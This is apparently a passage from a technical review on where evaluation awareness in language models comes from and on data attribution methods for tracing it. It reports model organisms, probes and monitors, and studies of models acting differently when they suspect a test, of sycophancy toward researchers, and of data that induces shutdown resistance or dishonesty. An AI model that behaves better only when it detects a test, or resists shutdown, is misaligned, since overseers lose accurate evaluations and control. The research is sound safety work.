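| Dataset | No added prompt | X100 | X100, told it is an evaluation | X100, told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
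| MMLU | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| IFEval | 0.7% | 2.8% | 51.4% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The last two columns are good evidence that the sign depends on the model's view of its situation. On HarmBench, one sentence in the system prompt changes how often the sign appears from almost never to almost always. AgentHarm, where the model uses tools over several steps, is an exception. The sign appeared there in only 6.3% of cases even when the prompt announced an evaluation, which Donnelly and colleagues attribute to a format that differs from the training data.

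When the organism has to judge for itself whether it is being tested, it mainly reacts to exam questions. Across 3,176 prompts, its use of the section sign correlated with the original model's remarks about test questions (Kendall's tau of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement) and slightly negatively with remarks about the user's intent to evaluate it (−0.09). Remarks about the user's intent were concentrated in the safety benchmarks, which are the tests developers worry about. So even though the organism was purpose-built, it is good at recognizing exams but rarely marks a plain harmful request as a test. Attribution scores for the section sign would therefore concern its ability to recognize exams, and might reveal little about its ability to recognize safety tests.

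The organism also shows how hard it is to use activations as a target. Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes built without knowledge of the sign. The best probe, applied to activations from just before the reasoning began, predicted the sign with a median AUROC of only 0.66 across four benchmarks. Montoya and colleagues got 0.81 on their Nemotron organism and 0.71 on Qwen3.5, but they compared evaluation prompts with deployment prompts, which probably differ more than two prompts from the same benchmark.

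### Learning from descriptions

These organisms rely on out-of-context reasoning, the ability to recall facts from training and act on them when the prompt doesn't mention them. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) studies this ability as a building block of situational awareness. For example, a model trained on papers about a safety test might use that information the first time it encounters the test, without having seen an example.

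"Taken Out of Context" invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. One description said that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. The paper fine-tuned models on the descriptions and then asked them how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary English question. The training text contained no German replies from Pangolin, and the prompt didn't mention German.

GPT-3-175B got at most 6% of answers right after fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description. Berglund and colleagues considered this no better than the 2% it scored without fine-tuning. It reached 17% after fine-tuning on 300 paraphrases of each description. A harder version of the test named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine a document about the company with one about the chatbot. The best model scored 9% on this version. These models are old and weak by current standards, and the later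 model organisms show much stronger effects.

Repeating a sentence about Pangolin word for word in the training data had almost no effect, but stating the same fact in many different ways did have one. In another experiment, two invented news sources disagreed about what each chatbot did. The model learned to believe the source that more often matched the demonstrations elsewhere in the data, choosing it 92% of the time when it was right in three cases out of four. In both experiments, an example's effect depended on the other examples, so a fixed attribution score for each document could not fully describe its effect.

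The third experiment resembles a removal test. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the full set of descriptions and a control model on the same set without Pangolin's, which made up less than 10% of the data. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning on movie reviews. The reward was up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. The model trained on Pangolin's descriptions answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. The control never found the reward for German, and its average stayed at about 0.95. These figures are averages over 50 runs, with ten reinforcement learning seeds for each of five fine-tuning seeds.

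The experiment had no random-removal baseline, but deleting random sentences about other chatbots probably wouldn't have had the same effect. The experiment also shows why it matters at which stage a developer measures a trait. The descriptions made it possible for the model to find German replies, and reinforcement learning then turned them into a habit that persisted even when the prompt named other chatbots. A target function measured right after SFT could therefore badly understate the documents' eventual effect.

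To act on a description, a model must also recognize that it applies to itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to an actor with amnesia who reads about himself in a newspaper and doesn't realize the story is about him. Donnelly and colleagues' model organism has a mild version of this problem. On most datasets, it writes the section sign less often when the system prompt doesn't identify it as an X100. The behavior is therefore influenced both by documents about X100 models and by whatever leads the model to believe it is an X100.

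In *Models that know how evaluations are designed score safer* (2026), Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues studied the effects of knowledge about testing itself. Donnelly and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with this one, summarize the result as showing that knowledge about evaluations acquired in training may make models safer even when they verbalize no awareness of being evaluated. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the scenario that worried Berglund and colleagues. Data attribution that targets VEA would miss the effect.

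Fine-tuning on documents about test design could raise a model's safety score in two ways. The model might learn to recognize safety tests and behave better only in them, or it might learn which answers people consider safe and give those answers everywhere. Comparing its behavior on tests and on realistic prompts would help distinguish the two. A developer would want to delete the documents in the first case and keep them in the second, but attribution to the safety score would rank them highly in both.

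Later work has found out-of-context effects in many settings. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews several, including models that could describe a habit they had learned in fine-tuning, such as writing insecure code, although no example had described it. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on documents about a character can link two of its behaviors, so that later fine-tuning on one also brings out the other. The fine-tuning examples demonstrate only the first behavior, and the second appears because the model was also trained on documents describing it. Attribution limited to the fine-tuning set would therefore find at most part of the cause.

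The examples responsible for evaluation awareness may therefore look nothing like a transcript in which a model recognizes a test. They could be essays about how companies evaluate AI systems or remarks about the code that evaluators like. Conversely, a document can state exactly the relevant fact and still have no effect on a given prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that training a model on a sentence of the form "A is B" doesn't make it more likely to answer "A" when given B.

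### Examples with no visible connection to tests

The documents in these experiments mention evaluations or evaluators, but training needn't mention either to have a related effect. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please the user, and found that the models became more sensitive to signs of evaluation. They argue that some behavior that looks like scheming may be an attempt to give AI researchers what they seem to want.

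The experiment used programming questions written in two styles, one typical of AI researchers and one typical of ordinary users. The system prompt asked the model to add type hints if it suspected an evaluation, and the score was how accurately the type hints separated the two styles. This evidence is limited because researchers also use deployed models, so a technical style doesn't prove that a question is a test, and a model trained to please people might simply pay more attention to who is writing. Still, the result fits Anthropic's guess that training Opus 4.5 to think about users' motives encouraged its remarks about testing.

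Sometimes even an attentive reader can't see the connection between a dataset and the behavior it instills. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) introduce this problem with an example from Anthropic, which found that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest. The researchers assembled 6,575 small datasets, each of which raises the rate of one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Many look as natural as real fine-tuning data. For 20% of the datasets, none of three AI auditors picked the right effect from a list.

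When 21 machine learning researchers tried to name a behavior that a dataset induced, they were right in only 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, because many of the datasets induce several behaviors. The best AI auditor scored 86% on the same datasets, but much of that came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets induced.

Ye and colleagues found that 72% of the datasets raised the target behavior in all five of the other models they tried. But many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning. None of the eight behaviors is evaluation awareness, but they are varied enough to make it a reasonable extrapolation that ordinary-looking data could instill that too.

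Filters that judge examples by their content can't be relied on to catch such data, but attribution might do better. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) tested this on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. The traits were harmless preferences for particular animals. Weckbecker and colleagues scored the training data with three methods, including EK-FAC, an approximation that makes influence functions computable for large language models. They then trained new models on the highest-scored or lowest-scored parts and averaged the results over ten seeds.

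EK-FAC worked well for predicting which examples would instill a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B. Fine-tuning on the top-scored 30% of examples produced as strong a preference as using the whole dataset, while the lowest-scored examples left the model with a weaker preference for dogs than before fine-tuning. The method separated the data less clearly when the target was elephants. On OLMo-3-7B, scores for whole examples were nearly useless except for dogs. Scores for individual tokens were more reliable, perhaps because only a few tokens in each example carry the trait and averaging over the example weakens their signal. The researchers found no consistent explanation for which cases worked, so a developer couldn't know in advance whether to trust the scores.

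Researchers also dispute how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If so, the effect may matter less in training that updates the whole model. Some of the clearest earlier results came from fine-tuning OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service, and the company doesn't disclose the details of that procedure.

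### From planted causes to natural ones

The model organisms show that chosen data can be enough to produce a form of evaluation awareness, or at least a response to it. They don't show whether natural evaluation awareness comes from any small set of examples. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw reasoning about evaluations grow in o3 during reinforcement learning that contained no alignment environments, and success with planted documents would not rule out that natural evaluation awareness arises this way.

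The amounts of data also differ greatly. Hua's and Donnelly's teams each used around 100 million tokens of documents written for the purpose, and *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviors, used 40,000 documents for each behavior. The responses with VEA that Bharadwaj and Kirk identified make up less than 0.1% of OLMo 3's SFT data. Far less data might have been enough for the organisms, but testing this would require retraining them with progressively fewer documents, mixed into ordinary data.

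Studies of evaluation awareness do not seem to include attribution scores. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues suggested using influence functions to study out-of-context reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues used their model organism to evaluate probes and other ways of reading activations, but they report no attribution scores for the 164,470 documents. Weckbecker and colleagues did compute scores and retrain, but they studied favorite animals rather than evaluation awareness.

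The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run with an existing model organism. Researchers could mix its documents into a normal SFT set, train a model, and score every example for its effect on type hints or the section sign. Knowing which documents they planted, they could count how many rank near the top before retraining anything. They should then delete whole groups, such as all the documents about one of the 11 key facts, and retrain, since any single document is largely redundant. A method meant to find natural causes, which are unlabeled and may be more thinly spread, should at least be able to find the planted documents.

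## How influence functions and datamodels predict the effect of removing examples

To score the documents in a model organism's training data, researchers need to predict how the model would have behaved without each one. Influence functions use calculus to make this prediction from a single trained model, while datamodels use statistics and require thousands of trained models. Both methods assign each example a number and predict the effect of deleting a group by adding its members' numbers.

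### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where they measure how much one observation affects an estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation below follows the survey by Deng and colleagues.

Take a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Training on n examples looks for the θ that minimizes the average loss

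L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

where ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on example z. In SFT, this is the negative log-probability of the example's response given its prompt. Call the trained parameters θ*.

If the weight of one example z changes by a small amount ε, training minimizes L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ) instead of L(θ). Setting ε to 0 gives the original training run, and setting it to −1/n cancels z's term in the average, which amounts to deleting z.

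As ε changes, the minimum moves. At a minimum the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every parameter, is zero:

∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Reweighting z barely moves the parameters in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the loss on the other examples would rise quickly, but it moves them far in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this difference.

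Changing the example's weight changes the parameters, which in turn changes the target function f. By the chain rule, f changes with the weight at the rate ∇f(θ*)ᵀ dθ/dε. Multiplying this rate by −1/n gives the predicted effect of deleting the example.

Papers disagree about the sign of the result. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trace the flip to whether a score describes giving an example more weight or leaving it out. Here a score is always the example's predicted contribution, meaning f with the example minus f without it:

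score(z) = −(1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The score uses the same sign convention as Δ(S) in the first section, so a positive score predicts that deleting the example would lower f by that amount. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters against the gradient of the loss. An example contributes to a trait if lowering its loss also raises f.

The formula needs a target function with a gradient, and a judge's yes-or-no verdict has none. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses as its target the average log-probability of a fixed set of responses that show the behavior under study.

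### A four-point example

Fitting a mean is the simplest case in which the formula can be checked by hand. Take the data points 0, 0, 0 and 4, a single parameter θ, and the loss ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ* = 1. Let f be the estimate itself, which makes its gradient 1. The curvature is also 1. The gradient of the loss on the point 4 is 1 − 4 = −3, and the score of that point is

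−(1/4) × 1 × 1 × (−3) = 0.75

The formula therefore predicts that removing the 4 will shift the estimate by −0.75. The remaining points are all 0, so the true shift is −1.

The gap arises because the formula is linear. The exact estimate is θ(ε) = (1 + 4ε)/(1 + ε), which has a slope of 3 at ε = 0, and the formula extends that slope to ε = −1/4. But removing the 4 also reduces the curvature from 1 to 3/4, so the estimate moves further than the formula predicts. Dividing the predicted change of 0.75 by the remaining curvature of 3/4 gives the exact change of 1.

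When k of the n points in a mean are removed, the influence-function formula predicts a fraction 1 − k/n of the true shift. The error is negligible for one example in an SFT set of 2.1 million, but for half the data the formula predicts only half the true shift. The mean is a one-parameter model with a perfectly regular loss, so the formula has no other source of error in this case.

### Making the curvature affordable

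Nobody can compute the exact formula for a large language model. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use in place of H⁻¹.

Most influence function methods start by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature. They then add a small constant λ, called damping, to its diagonal so that it can be inverted. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which first applied influence functions to large language models, does both.

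That paper also uses EK-FAC, which builds on an older approximation called K-FAC. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for a training example is a product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the error signal that comes back to its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these two are statistically independent, which lets it replace one large matrix with two small ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two small ones together have 34 million. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which takes another pass over the training data.

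The independence assumption and the separation of layers are both approximations, so EK-FAC captures interactions between parameters less accurately. Scoring also still requires a gradient for every training example, which on a large SFT set takes about as much computation as one epoch of training. Some researchers save time by scoring only the examples that share words with the target responses. This shortcut would be risky for evaluation awareness, since the responsible examples may never mention a test.

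Gradient similarity takes much less compute because it ignores curvature. It sets H to the identity matrix, so an example's score depends only on how well its gradient lines up with the target's. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) describe several versions in *dattri*. TracIn sums the products of the two gradients over several training checkpoints, Grad-Dot uses only one checkpoint, and Grad-Cos also divides out the gradients' lengths. Without the curvature term, the score doesn't discount gradient directions that most examples share. In an SFT set where nearly every response opens by restating the user's request, an example might score highly for VEA simply because it teaches that opening particularly well.

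Random projection shortens the gradients themselves. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) first replaces the network with a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients. This turns the problem into logistic regression, a simple classifier that already has a good leave-one-out formula. That formula includes a correction much like the division by 3/4 above. TRAK then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a far shorter vector, computes the scores from these vectors, and averages over several trained models. The short vectors can be stored, so a new target needs little extra work.

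Random projection roughly preserves the products between gradients, but it discards the curvature outside the smaller space. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) tests the linear model and the projection separately. The linear model kept around 75–80% of the examples at the top and bottom of the true ranking. Accuracy fell when gradients were projected to fewer dimensions. The method picked the correct top example in 68% of cases with 1,350 dimensions, but in only 26% with 450.

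TrackStar, a method designed for pretraining data, also compresses gradients. It estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients of both training examples and queries vary together, one block of the model at a time. Sindlinger and colleagues, who tested it alongside gradient similarity and K-FAC, rescaled every gradient to the same length so that a few examples with huge gradients wouldn't dominate the ranking. The resulting scores have no units, so they can rank documents by how much they matter for VEA, but adding up a thousand of them doesn't predict how many percentage points VEA would fall if those documents were removed.

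### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

Datamodels avoid gradients. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat the whole process of training and testing as a black box and fit a simple formula to its results:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction α of the examples.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset and measure f.
3. Record each subset as a list of ones and zeros that shows which examples it contains.
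4. Fit a linear regression that predicts f from these lists.

The regression gives each training example a weight, which estimates how much f rises, on average, when a subset includes that example. The weights have the same sign as the scores above. The regression's inputs record only whether each example was present, not its content. Because every run has its own random seed, the weights describe the data's average effect across runs rather than its effect on one particular model.

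There are usually too many examples for an ordinary regression, so Ilyas and colleagues added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. With a well-chosen penalty, a regression on 10,000 trained models predicted better than one on 300,000 models without a penalty.

Ilyas and colleagues found that a linear model fitted surprisingly well for image classifiers. For new random subsets, predicted and actual outputs correlated above 0.99. The linear model's weights also predicted the effect of targeted deletions of up to 2.6% of the data. For about half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, deleting 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the classifier get the image wrong. They admit they have little justification for why something as complicated as training a neural network should be so close to linear.

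Datamodels require many training runs. "Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" reports training 300,000 networks on 50% subsets of CIFAR-10, 600,000 on 75% subsets and 1.5 million on 10% subsets. This was feasible because each network took about 17 seconds to train on one GPU. If a supervised fine-tuning run took an hour, 300,000 runs in a row would take about 34 years. A developer could reuse the same runs for any number of target functions, and so study several traits, but studying even one trait would require the full set of runs.

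Datamodels did, however, inspire the usual yardstick for cheaper methods. Park and colleagues define the linear datamodeling score (LDS) as follows. Draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training set, each containing a fraction α of the examples. Train on each subset and measure f. Then predict f for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it:

LDS = rank correlation between f(Sⱼ) and Σ score(z) over all z in Sⱼ, for j = 1, …, m

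An LDS of 1 means the scores rank all the subsets correctly, and an LDS of 0 means they do no better than chance. Estimating it takes perhaps 100 to 500 trained models, far fewer than fitting a datamodel. When training is noisy, researchers train on each subset with several seeds and average f before computing the correlation.

LDS has two limitations that matter for removing a trait. It measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so scores that are a thousand times too small can still get a perfect result. It also uses random subsets, whereas a developer would delete the examples with the highest scores. A random half of the data still contains about half of every large group of examples, so LDS provides little evidence about the effect of removing a whole group.

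### Differentiating through the training run

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. If training stops early, the formula can be badly wrong, even for a mean. Suppose the estimate in the four-point example starts at 0 and takes only ten steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, reaching 0.65. Without the 4, it would have stayed at 0, so the true effect of removal is −0.65. The influence formula, applied at 0.65, predicts −0.84, which would put the new estimate below every remaining data point.

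Unrolled differentiation follows the training steps that took place. Giving an example slightly less weight slightly changes each step that used it. Every later step multiplies that change by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the curvature at that step. The change shrinks quickly in directions of high curvature, where later training effectively erases it, and survives in flat ones. Adding up what remains of these changes at the end of training gives the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the example's weight. In the example with ten steps, this method predicts −0.59, which is much closer to the true value. The remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation.

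Done naively, unrolling means storing the model's parameters at every step, which is impractical for a large model. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduce a cheaper method called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant, on average, within each. Consider a segment of K steps and a direction with curvature σ. The ordinary influence formula multiplies by 1/σ in that direction, and SOURCE multiplies by

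(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

SOURCE's factor almost equals the influence-function factor in steep directions but levels off at ηK in flat ones, because K steps of training can move the parameters only a limited distance. Treating the ten steps of the example as one segment gives −0.58.

This factor behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), so a damped influence function is roughly SOURCE with a single segment. The damping constant, which researchers otherwise tune by hand, then depends on how long training lasted.

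Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in their experiments, so SOURCE took about six times as much compute as influence functions with EK-FAC. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that SOURCE also assumes that gradients and curvature are independent within a segment, although in a real run each step depends on the last.

SOURCE can handle multi-stage training, which ordinary influence functions can't. It can estimate how much of an SFT example's effect remains after preference training by treating the two stages as separate segments. This would be useful for a model like OLMo 3, whose VEA rose in one stage and fell in the next. Reinforcement learning is harder because SOURCE treats the later stage's data as fixed, while in reinforcement learning the data depend on the model.

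*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It trains the model as usual, then goes backward through the run from the last step. At each step, it reloads the model's state and batch of examples, and calculates how much each example's weight affected f through that step. It also calculates how f depends on the model's state before that step, and uses the result to continue backward. The underlying algorithm, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), recomputes most intermediate states instead of storing them, and can handle models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

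MAGIC is by far the most accurate method here. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the small language model Gemma-2B on three instruction datasets with LoRA, then predicted the model's loss on MMLU questions if a random 1% of the examples were removed. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best older method. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes as well as their order.

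But these figures apply to a special setting in which Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the random seed and the order of the data, so two runs differed only in the deleted examples. MAGIC predicts the outcome of one particular run, while TRAK and EK-FAC are usually meant to predict an average over many runs. This probably explains part of the gap, since deleting a random 1% of the data changes the average very little. A developer would want the average too, because an effect that depends on one shuffling of the data may not appear in the next model. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds would provide it, but would require repeating the whole calculation for each seed.

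MAGIC's predictions are nearly perfect when 1% of the training data is removed but clearly less accurate at 20%, because even an exact derivative describes only small changes. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a proportionate effect on the final model. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, and finding a variant that is can take some work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and apply MAGIC only to the later steps, but then the examples used in the first steps get no scores.

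Each target function takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Sindlinger and colleagues had many separate queries to score, and they left out MAGIC and SOURCE for this kind of reason. A developer studying VEA may need less compute, because if the target is one number, such as an average over several hundred responses, a single backward calculation covers all of them.

### Which assumptions fail in fine-tuning

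SFT typically goes through the data only once or a few times, so it stops well short of a minimum. A neural network's loss also has many minima, and flat directions along which no single point is best. Under these conditions, the influence formula no longer predicts the effect of retraining.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the discrepancy into five parts:

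- **Warm start.** The formula describes small movements away from the trained model, but a real removal test goes back to the starting checkpoint, from which training may reach a different solution.
- **Proximity.** Damping keeps the predicted parameters close to the trained ones. Retraining has no such restraint.
- **Non-convergence.** The formula treats the trained model as a minimum, although more training would still have changed it.
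- **Linearization.** The formula replaces a curve with a straight line, as in the four-point example.
- **Solver error.** The software only approximates the product with the inverse curvature.

They measured each part on networks ranging from small classifiers to a two-layer language model, deleting one example at a time. The first three parts accounted for most of the total in every network. Non-convergence was the largest part for the language model, which they trained for only ten epochs to avoid overfitting.

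The influence scores did accurately predict what the paper calls the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one adjusts the trained model to do worse on example z while penalizing changes in its predictions on the training data and large movements of its parameters. The result approximates a model that has forgotten z but kept everything else it learned. On five small image classifiers, influence scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with this quantity and −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of actual retraining.

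Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining without an example, which is what people had assumed they estimated, but that the estimates are still good enough for jobs like finding mislabeled data. They even consider the estimated quantity preferable in one respect, because retraining mixes the effect of the deleted example with the effect of further training. This defense is fair if the purpose is to understand an existing model. But a developer who plans to delete examples and retrain needs to know what retraining will do, so any difference between the two quantities is error.

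Random seeds and hardware rounding add error to the scores themselves. Deng and colleagues explain in their survey that this noise can drown out the signal, and that the usual remedy is to average scores over several models. To save compute, some researchers instead average over checkpoints of one run, or over copies of one model with different parts randomly switched off.

Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that linearization error was small when they removed single examples but grew sharply as they removed more of the training set. The warm-start gap also grew. Influence functions are therefore least reliable for large deletions, which are the ones most likely to make a visible difference to VEA.

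According to work cited in the survey, influence functions also tend to rank examples that the model has learned well as unimportant, because the score is proportional to the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as the model becomes confident in the right response. If SFT has taught a model to remark on tests so thoroughly that it gives these remarks high probability, the examples that taught it may now have low scores.

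### When many examples teach the same thing

Redundancy is a harder problem, because it would remain even if every approximation above were perfect. Suppose that k examples teach a trait and that its strength is

s(k) = 1 − exp(−k/20)

The first few examples strengthen the trait a lot, and each later one adds less. With k = 200, the trait is at 0.99995 of its maximum, and deleting any one example lowers it by 0.0000023. The table compares the sum of these individual effects with the actual drop when the examples are deleted together.

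| Examples deleted | Sum of single effects | True loss of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000023 | 0.0000023 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.007 |
| 150 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| 180 | 0.0004 | 0.37 |
| 190 | 0.0004 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |

Adding up the single effects predicts that deleting all 200 examples would reduce the trait by about 0.0005. Deleting them would actually eliminate it, so the prediction is too small by a factor of more than 2,000. MAGIC would not help, because it computes the derivative at the full dataset exactly, and the derivative really is that small.

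A removal test could mislead a developer in the same way. A developer who correctly identified 100 of the 200 examples and deleted them would see the trait fall by 0.007, far less than the usual difference between two training runs, and might conclude that the examples did not contribute to it. Deleting progressively larger sets would show their effect, but only near the end, since most of the drop occurs when the last 20 or so examples are removed.

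The scores may still rank examples correctly even though their sizes are wrong. If irrelevant examples score exactly zero, the 200 responsible ones rank highest, and deleting them all reduces the trait far more than their scores predict. With real methods, though, approximation errors can easily obscure an effect of two parts in a million. Unusual examples can also outrank the responsible ones. Ten examples that each add 0.001 independently would rank above all 200, but deleting those ten would lower the trait by only about 0.01.

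Part of the problem is the scale on which f measures the trait. In this toy case, each deletion lowers the log-odds of the trait, log[s/(1 − s)], by about 0.05, whether it is the first or the hundredth, so single effects on that scale add up almost perfectly until few examples are left. Ilyas and colleagues similarly fitted datamodels to the margin between an image classifier's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one, rather than to whether the classifier was right. Such a scale helps to the extent that redundant examples keep making the model more confident. If the model stops learning from them, no change of scale will recover their effect.

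Datamodels seem better suited to predicting the effect of removing many examples at once, because they learn from training runs on subsets of the data that each leave out many examples. But this depends on the size of the subsets. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If every subset contains nearly all the data, it also contains plenty of other planes against blue skies, so the classifier always gets the photograph right and the regression has no variation to fit. Each of the similar images then gets a weight near zero, even if together they matter a lot.

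The toy formula shows how strong this effect is. For each subset size, the table gives the average weight that a regression fitted to unlimited training runs would assign to one of the 200 responsible examples.

| Data in each subset | Responsible examples kept, on average | Weight of one example | Sum of 200 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 198 | 0.0000026 | 0.0005 |
| 75% | 150 | 0.00003 | 0.006 |
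| 50% | 100 | 0.0004 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 40 | 0.007 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.018 | 3.7 |

With 99% subsets, the datamodel has the same weakness as an influence function. Even with 50% subsets, it misses more than nine-tenths of the group's effect. It detects the group only when subsets are so small that they often contain too few responsible examples to produce the full trait, which here means subsets of roughly 10–20%. Smaller subsets also reduce the number of runs needed to distinguish one of these weights from zero. If random seeds alone shift the trait by about 0.02 from run to run, this takes about 50,000 runs with 50% subsets but fewer than 1,000 with 10% subsets.

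Small subsets have their own drawbacks. The weights now add up to more than the whole trait, because the regression extends the steep part of the curve to the full dataset, where the curve is flat. The datamodel would therefore identify the group but overestimate the effect of deleting part of it. A model fine-tuned on a tenth of the data may also lack the trait for unrelated reasons, for example because it hasn't learned to write long reasoning. Small subsets also make small groups hard to find. If a behavior depends on three unusual examples, a 10% subset contains all three only about once in a thousand draws, and the regression spreads the effect over other examples that happened to be missing too. For these reasons, Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels at several subset sizes. In one case, the 10% version found a set of near-duplicates of a test image that the 50% version had missed.

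For an SFT set, nobody knows the right subset size in advance. A 10% subset of OLMo 3's data would still contain about 140 of the 1,400 responses in which Bharadwaj and Kirk's judge found VEA, and if 140 are enough to teach the habit, even that subset is too large. An alternative that takes less compute is to sort the examples into groups and include or exclude each group as a whole. With 20 groups, the regression has only 20 weights to estimate, so a few dozen training runs might be enough. Redundant examples in the same group are also removed together, so they can't mask each other's effect. But if half of the examples that teach the trait are in one group and half in another, each half will make up for the loss of the other, and both groups will appear to matter little unless some runs leave out both.

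## Turning a disposition into something attribution can score

The gradient-based methods in the previous section need a target function f that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Evaluation awareness is a tendency that appears across many prompts and wordings, so a developer has to choose a measurable stand-in for it.

### From verdicts to gradients

VEA is the obvious candidate, because judges can already measure it. A judge's verdict on one finished answer has no gradient, but the rate of VEA does. Let c(y) be 1 if the judge finds VEA in answer y and 0 if it doesn't. For a prompt x, the VEA rate is

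p(θ) = Σ P(y | x, θ) c(y)

summed over every answer the model could write. Changing the parameters leaves the verdicts alone and only makes some answers likelier than others. Differentiating the log-odds of p gives

∇ log[p/(1 − p)] = (average of ∇ log P(y | x, θ) over answers with VEA) − (the same average over answers without VEA)

provided the model itself generated the answers. A developer can therefore sample many answers, have the judge sort them into two piles, and compute ordinary log-probability gradients for each pile. The log-odds scale also suits redundant examples, whose effects add up better on it.

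Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning use the same idea. *CUPID* (2025) estimates how much each training demonstration contributes to a robot's expected return, an outcome rather than a piece of text. *BXRL* (2026) describes a similar target for reinforcement learning and suggests replacing it with any differentiable measure of behavior.

The difficulty is that VEA is rare. At a rate of 3%, a thousand sampled answers contain about 30 with VEA, and those may resemble one another. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used toxic text from an existing benchmark as its target because the model's own toxic completions were too rare and too alike. This makes the target easier to build, but the target no longer equals the gradient of the model's own rate of the behavior.

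### The probability of one sentence

The log-probability of a fixed sentence would work as an attribution target and requires hardly any sampling. Aranguri (2026), in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, used such probabilities for monitoring. At each sentence boundary in a model's reasoning, Aranguri appended "The user might be testing" and multiplied the probabilities the model gave to the phrase's successive tokens.

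With Kimi K2.5, the probability from one sampled answer per prompt separated Fortress prompts from WildChat conversations with an AUROC of 0.79, while counting VEA in 100 answers per prompt reached only 0.75. On Fortress, whether a particular answer contained VEA explained 0.4% of the variance in the probability, but whether the prompt ever produced VEA in 100 answers explained 24.9%. So the probability comes closer to measuring a disposition than a VEA count does.

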